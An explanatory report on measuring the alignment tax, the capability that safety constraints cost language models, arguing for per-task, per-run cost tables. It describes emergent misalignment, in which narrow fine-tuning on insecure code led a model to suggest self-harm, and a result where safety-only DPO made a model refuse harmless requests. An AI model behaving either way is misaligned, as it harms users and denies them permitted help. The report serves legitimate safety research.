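# Reporting the costs of AI safety constraints as distributions over tasks and training runs

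## Safety constraints, their costs and the single average

A safety constraint is anything a developer adds to the training or deployment of an AI model to make it safer, such as training examples in which the model refuses dangerous requests, a filter on the finished model's answers, or a penalty for drifting away from an earlier model that the developer trusts. These constraints can make a model worse at ordinary work. Researchers call the lost performance the alignment tax, or the safety tax, and usually report it as a single number, the average loss over a handful of tests after one training run. That average can be small even when the model has become much worse at one kind of work, or when repeating the same training would have gone badly.

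### How developers train and test a language model

A large language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. This stage, pretraining, gives it broad knowledge but little tendency to do what a user asks. Fine-tuning is any further training on a smaller, chosen dataset. In the simplest kind, supervised fine-tuning, people write good answers to sample requests and the model learns to imitate them.

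In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), as *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes it, a language model writes two answers to a request and a person picks the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns from many such choices to score answers roughly as people would, and the language model then trains to earn high scores. The paper introduces direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. DPO trains the language model directly on the pairs, making the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one, and gives the most weight to pairs that the model still ranks incorrectly.

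A reward model is accurate only for answers that resemble the ones it learned from, so RLHF also charges the language model for moving away from its starting point. Training maximizes

average reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ reference model)

where the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far the trained model's output probabilities have moved from those of a fixed reference model, and β sets the price of moving. Suppose the reference model gives each of two possible next words a probability of one half, and the trained model gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. Had the probabilities stayed at one half, it would be zero. DPO has the same β inside its training formula and so applies the KL penalty implicitly. When the reference is a model that the developer trusts, the penalty is itself a safety constraint.

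Researchers measure what a model can do by running it on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a rule for marking the answers. A task is one kind of work with its own test and score, often a single benchmark, and a test item is one question in the test. Training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples. A seed is the number that fixes those choices, and a run is one complete training with one seed. Two runs that differ only in their seeds produce different models.

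### The cost table

The cost of a constraint for task *t* and run *s* is

c(t, s) = score on *t* without the constraint − score on *t* with it

in percentage points, so that a positive number is a loss and a negative number is a gain. With one row per task and one column per run, these numbers form a cost table. Ten tasks and five runs give fifty entries. A researcher who trains once fills in a single column, and one who then prints only the mean of that column has kept one number out of a possible fifty.

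Averaging over tasks is still current practice. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (Kim, Lian and colleagues, 2026) averages a model's scores on five benchmarks (general knowledge, instruction following, reasoning, code and mathematics) and defines the loss as the fall in that average. It also plots the five scores separately, but compares methods by the average. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines the alignment tax as the score on a general set of tests before safety training minus the score after it. It reports every benchmark and warns against reading the aggregate alone. Its results support the warning. After Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, was trained on safety data by supervised fine-tuning and then DPO, its score on the knowledge test MMLU fell by 2 points, while its score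 on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows instructions exactly, fell by 24.

Definitions also differ on how to treat gains. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the tax as the drop in reasoning performance, or zero if there is no drop. The cost table keeps gains as negative entries, because gains on some tasks cancel losses on others in the mean.

### Two baselines

The baseline "without the constraint" can be either the model before safety training or a second model that went through the same training minus the constraint. Suppose a company fine-tunes a model to draft contracts and adds a KL penalty to keep it close to a trusted model. The company tests the model on drafting, which it is supposed to learn, and on translation, which it could already do.

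| Task (invented scores) | Before fine-tuning | Fine-tuned, no penalty | Fine-tuned with penalty | Cost against earlier model | Cost against twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract drafting (new skill) | 40 | 70 | 45 | −5 | 25 |
| Translation (old skill) | 60 | 50 | 58 | 2 | −8 |

Against the earlier model the penalty looks nearly harmless, since drafting improved by 5 points and translation slipped by 2. Against the twin, the penalty cost 25 points of drafting skill that the model would otherwise have gained, and it preserved 8 points of translation that plain fine-tuning would have destroyed. Both columns are correct. A customer deciding whether to replace the old model needs the first, and a developer deciding whether to keep the penalty needs the second. They differ by the amount that the training would have moved the score anyway:

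(before − with) = (before − twin) + (twin − with)

which for drafting is −5 = −30 + 25. The choice also affects how the cost table works across runs. The earlier model is one fixed model, so every entry in a row starts from the same score, whereas each run with the constraint needs a twin of its own with the same seed.

The table contains two different failures. Forgetting is the loss of a skill the model once had, and it can be detected by comparing the model with its earlier version. Failure to learn shows up only in a comparison with the twin, because the model never had the skill. For example, *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) describes a model that could not learn most levels of a set of algebra exercises under a KL penalty. Rehearsing old material can prevent forgetting, but there is no reason to expect it to help a model that a constraint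 holds too close to its starting point.

Outsiders who study a released model usually have no otherwise identical model without safety training to compare it with. In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) made a substitute by editing the finished model's weights to remove the internal direction that drives refusals. This edit may not undo everything else that safety training changed, so the comparison could miss part of the cost. As a check, Yoon and colleagues also repeated safety training from scratch on matched models.

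### The history of the "alignment tax"

The term "alignment tax" covers extra developer time and computing power as well as test scores, according to *Alignment Tax*, an entry on LessWrong, an online forum about AI and rationality. The entry also describes two extremes: no tax, where nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned model, and a maximum tax, where alignment removes all of the performance.

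*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) credits the first study of the tax to Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. Their constraint was a prompt of fourteen invented conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant, which the model reads before each request. They ran the same models with and without the prompt, so the earlier model and the twin were the same. On two tests of writing Python code, small models did worse with the prompt, while the two largest, with 13 and 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), did better. On Lambada, a word-prediction test, the prompt caused a small loss that was about the same at every model size. Askell and colleagues therefore wrote of "taxes/bonuses", and they cautioned that the prompt's small tax did not show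 that stronger interventions would have no tax.

Training caused larger losses. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues used RLHF to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Human raters preferred the largest InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, but RLHF alone lowered scores on several public benchmarks. Ouyang and colleagues called this an alignment tax and worried that it would give people a reason to use unaligned models. They reduced these losses by mixing the RLHF updates with further training on pretraining text, which worked better than a stronger KL penalty. The losses below are derived from their published scores for the 175-billion-parameter models, with GPT-3 as the baseline and no worked examples in the prompt.

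| Task | Cost of RLHF alone | Cost of RLHF with pretraining text mixed in |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD v2 (questions about a passage) | 20.6 | 4.5 |
| French-to-English translation | 14.8 | 4.6 |
| DROP (reading with some arithmetic) | 14.5 | 12.3 |
| QuAC (questions in a conversation) | 8.0 | 1.0 |
| WSC (what a pronoun refers to) | 5.7 | 0.9 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible ending) | 3.8 | −2.6 |
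| SST (positive or negative reviews) | −2.2 | −0.2 |
| RTE (whether a conclusion follows) | −14.1 | −10.5 |
| Mean of the eight | 6.4 | 1.2 |

Ouyang and colleagues do not report such a mean, and it is rough because the eight tests do not all use the same scale, but a short summary would quote this kind of figure. On DROP, the repaired model still lost 12.3 of GPT-3's 27.5 points. The gain on RTE cancels most of that loss in the mean, which falls from 6.4 points to 1.2 and makes the repair look nearly complete. The DROP loss also depends on the comparison. With worked examples in the prompt, the repaired model lost only 1.9 points. Compared with a GPT-3 that OpenAI had fine-tuned on human demonstrations alone, plain RLHF lost 2.7 points on DROP rather than 14.5.

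These figures come from models that are now several generations old, so they are not estimates of the tax in 2026. Even in that early period, the results went in both directions. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) describes RLHF experiments from 2022 in which the training lowered the performance of models below about ten billion parameters and raised that of larger ones. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives an average score over 28 exams of 73.7% before RLHF and 74.0% after it, and concludes that the training did not substantially alter the model's capability. However, 15 of the 28 scores fell. The microeconomics score dropped by 13.3 points, while the chemistry score rose by 13.4. Some of these changes may be due to chance, because the exams are short, but the average would be the same even if all of them were real.

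### An average cost of one point

The following cost table is invented. It has five tasks and four runs, and the mean of its twenty entries is exactly 1.

| Task (invented costs) | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | −12 | −10 | −11 | 12 | −5.25 |
| Summarizing | −9 | −8 | −10 | 11 | −4.0 |
| Answering questions | −8 | −9 | −7 | 10 | −3.5 |
| Writing code | −7 | −9 | −8 | 15 | −2.25 |
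| Translating | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20.0 |
| Mean | −3.2 | −3.2 | −3.2 | 13.6 | 1.0 |

Translation loses 20 points in every run, so more runs would not remove the loss, and a firm that uses the model only to translate will see it whichever run it uses. Run 4 fails differently. It differs from the other runs only in its seed, but it loses at least 10 points on every task, including the four that improved in the other runs, so a developer who happened to deploy it would have a model that is worse at everything.

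If all twenty entries were 1 instead, every user would lose one point on every task in every run, which most people would accept for a real improvement in safety. The mean would still be 1, so a reader who has only the mean cannot tell the two tables apart. Reporting one run does not help. In the first table, three of the four models gain an average of 3.2 points each and the fourth loses an average of 13.6, so none of them matches the overall average loss of one point. If the four runs are equally likely, a developer who trains once has a three in four chance of reporting the gain and a one in four chance of reporting the loss.

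A single average can hide a large loss on one task, in large part because gains on other tasks offset it. If no task improved, a mean loss of 1 point over five tasks would limit the average loss on any one task to 5 points, because the five task means have to add up to 5. Once some tasks improve, that limit no longer holds. The limit is also looser when there are more tasks. With fifty tasks and no gains, one task could lose 50 points while the mean stayed at 1. Adding benchmarks to a report therefore makes the average a weaker check on the worst task, unless the report also prints the separate scores.

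### Reading the cost beside the safety gained

A penalty with its strength set to zero has a cost of zero on every task and in every run. Weak constraints have low costs for the same reason, so readers can't interpret a low cost without knowing how much safety the constraint provided. Yoon and colleagues found that safety training for Qwen3, an open model from Alibaba, seemed to have a low cost in some languages other than English. The cost was low because the training had largely failed in those languages, where users remained more exposed to harmful answers.

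The choice of training set involves the same trade-off. *Safety Tax* (2025), which applied the idea to reasoning models (models that write out intermediate steps before they answer), reports that training on blunt refusals lowered reasoning accuracy by about 15 points in each of two models. A second safety dataset, SafeChain, reduced harmful answers less in one of them, which the paper treats as another point on the same trade-off.

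Kim and colleagues report both the capability lost and the harmlessness gained. Training Llama 3.1 8B on a full set of preferences about harmlessness lowered average capability by 5.4 points and raised agreement with those preferences by 8.7 points. Training on a random twentieth of the data lowered capability by 1.1 points and raised agreement by 7.0. Kim and colleagues subtract the loss from the gain, weighting the two equally, and by that measure the small sample does much better. The full set is the better choice for a developer who values a point of harmlessness at more than about 2.6 points of capability, and the measurements don't determine which weighting is right.

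*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation methods, argues for measuring safety and usefulness together and against assuming that a loss is unavoidable. Canale goes further by fixing the safety level, defining the tax as the capability lost in bringing a model to a stated safety target. Two constraints can then be compared by capability lost alone, without an exchange rate between safety and capability, provided that the developer can adjust the strength of each until it reaches the target.

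## How the cost differs between tasks

The same constraint can improve a model at one kind of work and stop it from learning another. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, by Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, reports both effects. The earlier example of a model that could not learn most of its algebra exercises comes from this paper. It compares five constraints on several harmless tasks, so its results are unusually close to a filled-in cost table.

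### Five ways to protect a fine-tuning service

Many companies let customers fine-tune a model through an online service without handing over the model itself. One danger is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general. In the case that drew attention to the problem, which Betley and colleagues reported in 2025, a model learned to write code with hidden security holes and afterwards suggested self-harm in reply to everyday questions. The training data can look innocent, so the company can't rely on checking it. Kaczér and colleagues looked for a safeguard that a company could add to every customer's training, and they wanted to know what it would do to customers whose tasks were harmless. They tested these constraints:

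- A KL penalty, with the original model as the reference.
- LDIFS, a penalty on changes in the model's activations, the numbers that its layers pass to one another.
- Persona steering. The researchers first compute an "evil" direction, the average difference between the model's activations when its instructions tell it to be evil and when they tell it to be helpful. They add this direction to the activations during training and remove it afterwards. Because the direction already supplies the evil behavior, the training data put less pressure on the weights to produce it.
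- Inoculation prompting, which does the same with words. During training, the model's instructions tell it that it is an evil, malicious assistant, and in use they do not.
- Interleaving, which mixes ordinary question-and-answer examples into the customer's data, usually 5% extra. A refined version, Interleaving++, picks the examples that misaligned models find much harder to predict than an aligned model does, and leaves out refusals.

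To measure the protection, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, on subtly harmful answers about code, law, medicine and security, then gave it 24 open-ended prompts on other subjects. Without a safeguard, between 4% and 26% of its answers were misaligned, depending on the dataset. The KL penalty removed about 90% of these misaligned answers. On average, persona steering removed 97% and Interleaving++ removed 94%. Inoculation prompting removed roughly a third to a half, and LDIFS almost none.

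### Ordinary and altered arithmetic

For the harmless tasks, Kaczér and colleagues built an arithmetic test with four levels. At the lowest level, the symbols have their usual meanings, so (4 + 2) × (4 ÷ 2) − 2 equals 10. At the next level, plus and times swap meanings, so the same expression means (4 × 2) + (4 ÷ 2) − 2, which equals 8. The two remaining levels change the other signs as well, and the result is then 9 or 2/3. The model has to learn the new rules from solved exercises, even though they conflict with what it learned about these symbols in pretraining.

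They also used FoQA, a set of questions in Faroese about short passages. Faroese has about 70,000 speakers and makes up little of models' training data. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers.

| Training | Ordinary arithmetic | Altered, level 1 | Altered, level 2 | Altered, level 3 | Faroese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.8 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 37.0 | 30.0 | 34.3 | 37.7 | 41.6 |
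| With KL penalty | 48.2 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 44.6 |
| With LDIFS | 36.0 | 29.4 | 34.9 | 37.7 | 39.5 |
| With persona steering | 36.8 | 34.9 | 31.8 | 39.2 | 48.8 |
| With inoculation prompting | 35.9 | 34.6 | 33.9 | 38.4 | 43.0 |
| With Interleaving++ | 37.1 | 36.1 | 32.5 | 38.5 | 40.3 |

On ordinary arithmetic and Faroese, the model did better with the KL penalty than without it, so the costs are −11.2 and −3.0 points. On the altered levels, the costs are 30.0, 33.3 and 37.7 points. The penalized model's scores there, 0, 1 and 0, are the same as before training, so it had learned nothing. Kaczér and colleagues take this as a sign that the penalty inhibits learning when a task requires behavior very different from the original model's. That can't be the whole explanation, because they chose Faroese as another task whose answers have a low probability under the original model, and the model's score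 on it rose from 0 to 44.6 with the same penalty. Their experiments don't establish why the two tasks differ.

Against the original model, the penalized one lost nothing on any of the five tasks, and its mean score rose by 10 points.

The other constraints reduced performance by at most 2.5 points on any task in the table, but LDIFS prevented almost no misalignment. Interleaving++ gave strong protection, but models trained with it gave incoherent answers to the open-ended prompts between 11% and 15% of the time, compared with about 2% or less under the KL penalty. A company that cared mostly about sensible conversation would therefore prefer the KL penalty.

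Kaczér and colleagues also tested whether the model could still learn the narrow bad behavior in the customer's data under each safeguard, and they count it as a drawback if it could not. On the code data, the KL penalty cut the share of answers showing this behavior from 52% to 26%, while Interleaving++ did not reduce it. Few people need a model that writes insecure code, but the result is consistent with how the penalty is calculated, since it can limit useful learning as well as harmful learning.

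Most of these scores come from a single training run each. Kaczér and colleagues repeated the Faroese test with five seeds for persona steering and inoculation prompting, and both still scored higher on average than plain fine-tuning (48.9 and 43.2, against 40.7). The published repeat doesn't include the KL penalty, so the penalty's 3-point gain may be partly luck. Luck is much less likely to explain the altered arithmetic results, where the gap is at least 30 points at all three levels.

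The altered arithmetic is an extreme case, though. Kaczér and colleagues designed it as a stress test to expose constraints that hold a model too close to its starting point, and they say how much the KL penalty would hurt real customers is an open question. They chose the penalty's strength by its effect on misalignment, without looking at the harmless tasks. From five strengths between 0.01 and 1, they picked 0.1, which removed most of the general misalignment and still let the model learn some of the narrow behavior. A weaker penalty might have let the model learn the new rules, but it would have protected much less against misalignment. At a strength of 0.03, the model trained on legal data still gave misaligned answers 18% of the time, compared with 25% with no penalty.

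### The same constraints under reinforcement learning

Kaczér and colleagues also trained the smaller Qwen2.5 3B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. They used GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to each question and learns to favor those that score above the group's average. Each accuracy below is a mean over three seeds, measured on 100 problems not used in training.

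| Training | Accuracy (%) | Cost against unconstrained training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.3 | |
| Reinforcement learning, no constraint | 90.7 | 0 |
| With interleaving, 5% extra data | 91.3 | −0.6 |
| With inoculation prompting | 91.0 | −0.3 |
| With KL penalty, strength 0.1 | 87.7 | 3.0 |
| With KL penalty, strength 0.3 | 78.3 | 12.4 |
| With KL penalty, strength 1 | 61.3 | 29.4 |
| With persona steering, strength 1 | 66.0 | 24.7 |
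| With persona steering, strength 5 | 38.3 | 52.4 |

Persona steering had the best Faroese score and did well on the altered arithmetic. In this experiment, however, the weaker version removed the whole benefit of training, and the stronger version left the model far worse than before training. Accuracy under steering also varied widely between seeds, with a standard deviation of about 10 points. The experiment can't show whether mathematics caused the poor results, because the model and the kind of training also changed. A company that had tested persona steering only on Faroese would still have expected a gain.

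The cost of the KL penalty follows a smoother pattern, growing as the penalty gets stronger. The 3-point cost at the lightest setting could be chance, since it is about as large as the normal variation between unconstrained runs (a standard deviation of 2.9), but the 29-point cost at the heaviest setting is too large to plausibly be chance. These penalty strengths are not comparable with those in the fine-tuning experiments, because here the penalty is weighed against a reward that has its own scale. Interleaving and inoculation prompting again had no measurable cost.

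### How the mix of tasks sets the average

The KL penalty's average cost depends on how many of a company's customers have tasks like the altered arithmetic. On the two tasks where the penalty helped, the mean cost was −7.1 points, and on the three where the model learned nothing it was 33.7. If a share *p* of all tasks behave like the failures and the rest like the successes, then

mean cost = (1 − *p*) × (−7.1) + *p* × 33.7

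| Share of tasks like the altered arithmetic | Mean cost of the KL penalty |
|---|---|
| 0% | −7.1 |
| 5% | −5.0 |
| 10% | −3.0 |
| 20% | 1.1 |
| 60% (the mix in the experiment) | 17.4 |

If 5% of tasks were like this, the company could truthfully report that the penalty improves customers' results by an average of five points, even though one customer in twenty had paid for training that taught the model nothing. The average stays favorable until such tasks make up more than roughly one in six.

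The last row shows how much the result depends on the choice of tests. Three of the five tests in the experiment are altered levels, so a plain mean over the five shows a large cost from the penalty. With the same model and penalty, a mean over one altered level and nineteen tests like the other two would show a gain. Neither mix estimates real demand, because Kaczér and colleagues did not measure how often customers bring tasks like the altered levels. A firm whose internal codes reuse familiar symbols with different meanings might bring such tasks, but the penalty's effect on that work has not been tested.

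### Gains and losses under RLHF

Gains and losses also offset each other outside fine-tuning services. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, the averages are nearly equal, but the 28 exam scores moved by an average of 5.5 points in one direction or the other. Both chemistry exams rose by more than 11 points, and both economics exams fell by more than 6. The mathematics scores moved in no consistent direction. The score on AMC 12, a high-school competition, rose from 20% to 32%, while the score on AP Calculus fell by 8.9 points.

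These differences can't all be read as real changes in skill. The AMC 12 has 25 questions, so its 12-point gain is three more correct answers. GPT-4 wrote out an explanation with some randomness before choosing each answer, so even an unchanged model might score differently on a second run, and the report gives no error bars. The comparison also covers only the multiple-choice sections. OpenAI left out the written answers because RLHF makes a model better at following instructions, which would have favored the RLHF model. The scores are therefore compatible with either large or fairly small differences between subjects, and the average can't show which is correct.

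In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) tracked the losses during training. They started with OpenLLaMA 3B, a small open model that they had already trained to follow instructions. In each round, they had the model write several answers to each request, then trained it on the answer that a reward model scored highest. As the reward rose, scores on French-to-English translation and reading comprehension kept falling, while scores on common-sense questions rose at first and then fell. A developer who stopped early would have recorded a gain in common sense, while one who trained longer would have recorded a loss. Each entry in a cost table therefore applies to a particular amount of training as well as a particular task.

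Lin and colleagues then compared ways to reduce the losses. The most effective was also one of the simplest. Model averaging sets every weight in the network to a point between its values before and after RLHF:

averaged weight = (1 − α) × weight before + α × weight after

The averaged model is the original when α is 0 and the fully trained one when α is 1. For a given amount of reward, averaging preserved more of the old abilities than nearly all the alternatives, which included stopping early and penalizing changes to the weights. Every method that protected those abilities, including averaging, gave up some reward. Averaging also beat rehearsal with pretraining text on two of three benchmarks, even when Lin and colleagues used four times as much of that text as RLHF data. They suspect that the sample, about 0.01% of the pretraining data, was too small to cover what the model knew. Ouyang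 and colleagues had used the same kind of rehearsal on InstructGPT.

The best-known evidence that alignment training need not reduce capability comes from Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). Bai and colleagues trained models of several sizes with RLHF and compared them with the raw models on seven language benchmarks. Small models lost accuracy on a wide range of tests. The models with 13 and 52 billion parameters outperformed their raw versions when the prompt contained no worked examples and matched them when it did. RLHF also made models already trained on code better at programming. The paper's answer to whether alignment training compromises capability is "an almost-categorical no" for large models.

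The word "almost" is there because the large models did not improve on one of the seven benchmarks, TriviaQA, which tests general knowledge. The main chart plots the mean of all seven, so this exception is visible only in the results for each task. One flat or falling score out of seven is still a good result, and much better than the InstructGPT results from the same year.

It is less clear that the gain came from making the models safer. Bai and colleagues trained for helpfulness and harmlessness together, and their baseline was a model with neither. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, an essay on an AI safety forum, cites their results as a sign that alignment can add to capability. One commenter objected that training that rewarded helpfulness and ignored harmlessness would probably also show no loss, and perhaps a gain. A comparison with the raw model can't isolate the cost of harmlessness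 training, because the benefits of helpfulness training may hide it. Isolating that cost would require a comparison with a model that had the same training for helpfulness alone.

### Methods designed to leave other skills alone

Recent methods try to change a model's behavior on dangerous requests without touching the parts of the network that do other work. Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, do this with linear algebra. They feed the model 1,000 sample questions on common sense, mathematics and code, and collect the activations that reach each layer in a matrix *K*. A layer with weights *W* turns these into *WK*. If safety training changes the weights by an amount Δ for which Δ*K* = 0, then

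(*W* + Δ)*K* = *WK* + Δ*K* = *WK*

and the layer's output on those questions stays the same. The changes that satisfy this condition make up what mathematicians call a null space. Before each training step, the method strips out the part of the safety update that lies outside it. In practice no direction is entirely unused, so Niu and colleagues allow changes along directions that the sample questions barely use, and the protection is approximate.

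The method made both Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B much safer. On HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, the success rate fell from 7.5% to 0.2% for Llama and from 13.8% to 0.5% for Qwen. Each model was also tested on seven general benchmarks, with scores averaged over three runs. Thirteen of the fourteen scores either rose or fell by less than one point. The exception was Llama's score on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, which fell from 96.2 to 93.2.

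In the results that Niu and colleagues published, the coding scores moved by less than 0.1 points in both models, and no mathematics score fell by more than 0.7. These results don't support the later account in *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026), which describes the exceptions as losses in mathematics and coding and offers a theory of why those skills would suffer. The evidence for a loss in mathematics is slightly stronger in relative terms, because Llama's score on a set of olympiad problems fell from 5.7 to 5.0, or about an eighth, but it is hard to detect a loss with a model that solves so few problems.

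The costs of other methods in the same experiments varied far more between tasks. With one called W-DOOR, Qwen lost only 1.5 points on MMLU, but its score on MATH, a set of competition problems, fell from 74.8 to 37.2.

A second approach, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), needs no sample questions. It freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on to each layer, which can change the layer's behavior in only a few directions. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (Mou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared LoRA with ordinary training of all the weights, using only safety data, and tested conversation, knowledge, mathematics and code. With LoRA and supervised fine-tuning on refusals, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B lost less than 2% of their original score on every test. The exceptions were again outside mathematics and coding. A third model, Mistral 7B, lost 6% on MMLU and 5% in conversation,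 while its mathematics score improved.

Training all the weights produced one of the most lopsided results on record. After DPO on safety data alone, Llama 3.1 8B had these scores:

| Test | Before | After | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 54.5 | 11.8 | 42.7 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 45.8 | 45.8 | 0 |
| HumanEval (code) | 68.6 | 67.4 | 1.2 |

A developer who tested only mathematics and code would have concluded that this safety training barely reduced the model's performance. The model had probably not forgotten what it knew. MMLU questions have four options, so blind guessing earns about 25%, and a score of 11.8 suggests that the model often failed to pick an option at all. Mou and colleagues read answers from the models trained only on safety data and found that they frequently refused harmless requests. A refusal is as useless to a user as a lapse of memory, but a developer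 would fix the two differently. MMLU scores also depend on how the tester asks the questions. Sun and colleagues measured the same original Llama model at 71.1, almost 17 points higher. Adding general data to the DPO training brought the score back to 55.0 but left much weaker protection against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training).

Whether LoRA's cost looks small also depends on which tests are used. Sun and colleagues applied LoRA to the same Qwen model, with supervised fine-tuning on a different safety dataset. The model's MMLU score fell by 2 points, close to the 1-point fall that Mou and colleagues found. But its score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions exactly, fell from 64.3 to 51.4, and Llama's fell from 67.3 to 51.2. Mou and colleagues did not run IFEval. The different training data may explain part of the gap, but the tests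 behind LoRA's reputation for preserving performance might have missed the largest drop in performance.

Sun and colleagues' projection method removes from each safety update the part that would affect performance on a small set of reference data. Without the projection, safety training by supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO lowered Qwen's IFEval score from 64.3 to 51.9 and its MMLU score from 73.5 to 72.1. With it, IFEval was 64.0, but MMLU fell further, to 70.6. The method therefore greatly reduced the total drop in scores but shifted some of it to MMLU.

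The choice of reference data affects which skills get worse. In a test with DPO alone, Sun and colleagues used reference data about truthfulness and restored most of the accuracy that Qwen had lost on short factual questions, but its IFEval score was 1.5 points lower than with ordinary DPO. Reference data about helpfulness did little to restore accuracy on the factual questions. Using both kinds protected both skills. A developer who uses such a method has to decide in advance which skills to sample, and has no similar assurance that the others will be protected.

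## Why a constraint falls hardest on some tasks

A developer who can run only a few tests has to guess which tasks a constraint will harm most, and the best guess depends on what causes the harm. A KL penalty might reduce performance most where the reference model gives the right answers a very low probability. Safety training might do the most harm to tasks that depend on the same internal features as the behavior it changes. Or the harm might be greatest on whatever is rare in the training data, because training minimizes average loss. Each explanation has some evidence, but none yet explains why a model trained under a KL penalty scored zero on altered arithmetic.

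### Distance from the reference model

Suppose a model has to produce a single token, the word or piece of a word that it predicts at each step. The reference model gives the right token probability *p*, and the trained model gives it *q*. Fine-tuning with a KL penalty of strength λ minimizes

−ln *q* + λ × [*q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))]

The expression in square brackets is the KL divergence. It treats all the wrong tokens as one alternative, because the cheapest way to raise *q* is to shrink them all in proportion. Setting the derivative to zero gives

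1/*q* = λ(logit *q* − logit *p*), where logit *x* = ln(*x*/(1 − *x*))

The left side is the benefit of raising *q* slightly, and the right side is the added penalty. As *q* grows, the benefit falls and the added penalty rises, so there is exactly one solution. Without the penalty, *q* would approach 1.

| Probability under the reference (*p*) | *q* at λ = 0.1 | *q* at λ = 0.3 | *q* at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
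| 1 in 2 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| 1 in 10 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.48 |
| 1 in 100 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.28 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.97 | 0.49 | 0.18 |
| 1 in a million | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.04 |

At a strength λ of 0.1, the penalty barely reduces performance unless the right token was extremely unlikely before training. The token's probability after training is below one half only when its initial probability *p* is below 1/(1 + e^(2/λ)), which is about two in a billion at a strength of 0.1, one in 800 at 0.3 and one in eight at 1. The same penalty can therefore have little effect on performance in most tasks but reduce it sharply in a few.

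Results from *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* show a similar pattern. Without a penalty, the model trained on bad medical advice gave such advice in 52% of its answers to medical questions. At penalty strengths of 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 and 1, it did so in 53%, 53%, 36%, 7% and 1% of answers. The probability of a token that started at one in a million would change in much the same way, with no effect at 0.03 and a steep fall between 0.1 and 0.3. The resemblance is only suggestive, since nobody measured the starting probabilities and a medical answer has many tokens.

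### From a graded cost to a score of zero

The formula predicts a partial loss on the altered arithmetic. At the strength Kaczér and colleagues used, 0.1, a one-in-a-million token would still come out right 69% of the time. The exercises take up to three steps, and if each step depended on one such token, the model would get all three right about a third of the time. Plain fine-tuning solved 30% to 38% of the exercises, so the score would still be at least 10%. It would take around ten such tokens per exercise to bring the score close to zero.

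A few tokens can decide a whole answer. Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025), in *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, trained a small GPT-2 model to add numbers step by step, then used reinforcement learning to extend it to longer numbers. The final answer was always wrong if the model got any of a handful of "critical tokens" wrong. These came mainly at the steps where it had to process an extra digit. Under a standard KL penalty, the probability of the right choice at these tokens often fell back to its starting level. When Vassoyan and colleagues weakened the penalty wherever the original model was unsure, the model learned much better.

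That remedy might not help with altered arithmetic, because the original model probably assigns a very high probability to 4 + 2 being 6. The training methods also differ, since Kaczér and colleagues fine-tuned their model on solved exercises, which always included the right answer. The addition model was trained by reinforcement learning and received a reward only when its final answer was correct, so a model that never succeeds has nothing to learn from.

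How the penalty adds up over tokens could matter more. Suppose the training code averaged the −ln *q* terms over a 20-token answer but summed the penalty. A nominal strength of 0.1 would then act like a strength of 2, and a one-in-a-million token would end up with a probability of about 5%. Three such tokens in a row would come out right about once in 10,000 attempts, which would look like zero. The paper's formula doesn't specify the averaging, but the code is public and would show which method it uses.

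A stronger effective penalty would also have applied to the Faroese questions, which the model learned without trouble. Both tasks began with scores at or near zero, but a score of zero is a poor measure of distance. The Faroese answers are short phrases taken from a passage. A model that replies with a full sentence fails the exact-match test even if it gives the right phrase a fairly high probability. Comparing the reference model's probabilities for the right tokens on the two tasks would show whether the tasks differ in distance.

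Training may also have ended too early. The model went through the exercises only once, with a declining learning rate. In the one-token calculation, nothing blocks progress, because the penalty has no slope at the starting point and the total loss falls all the way to the solution. But a real network has to learn one rule that works for every exercise, and even plain fine-tuning got most of them wrong. If the penalty slowed learning, the model might have run out of examples before it learned the rule. Longer training would help distinguish this from a penalty that keeps the model from learning the rule however long it trains.

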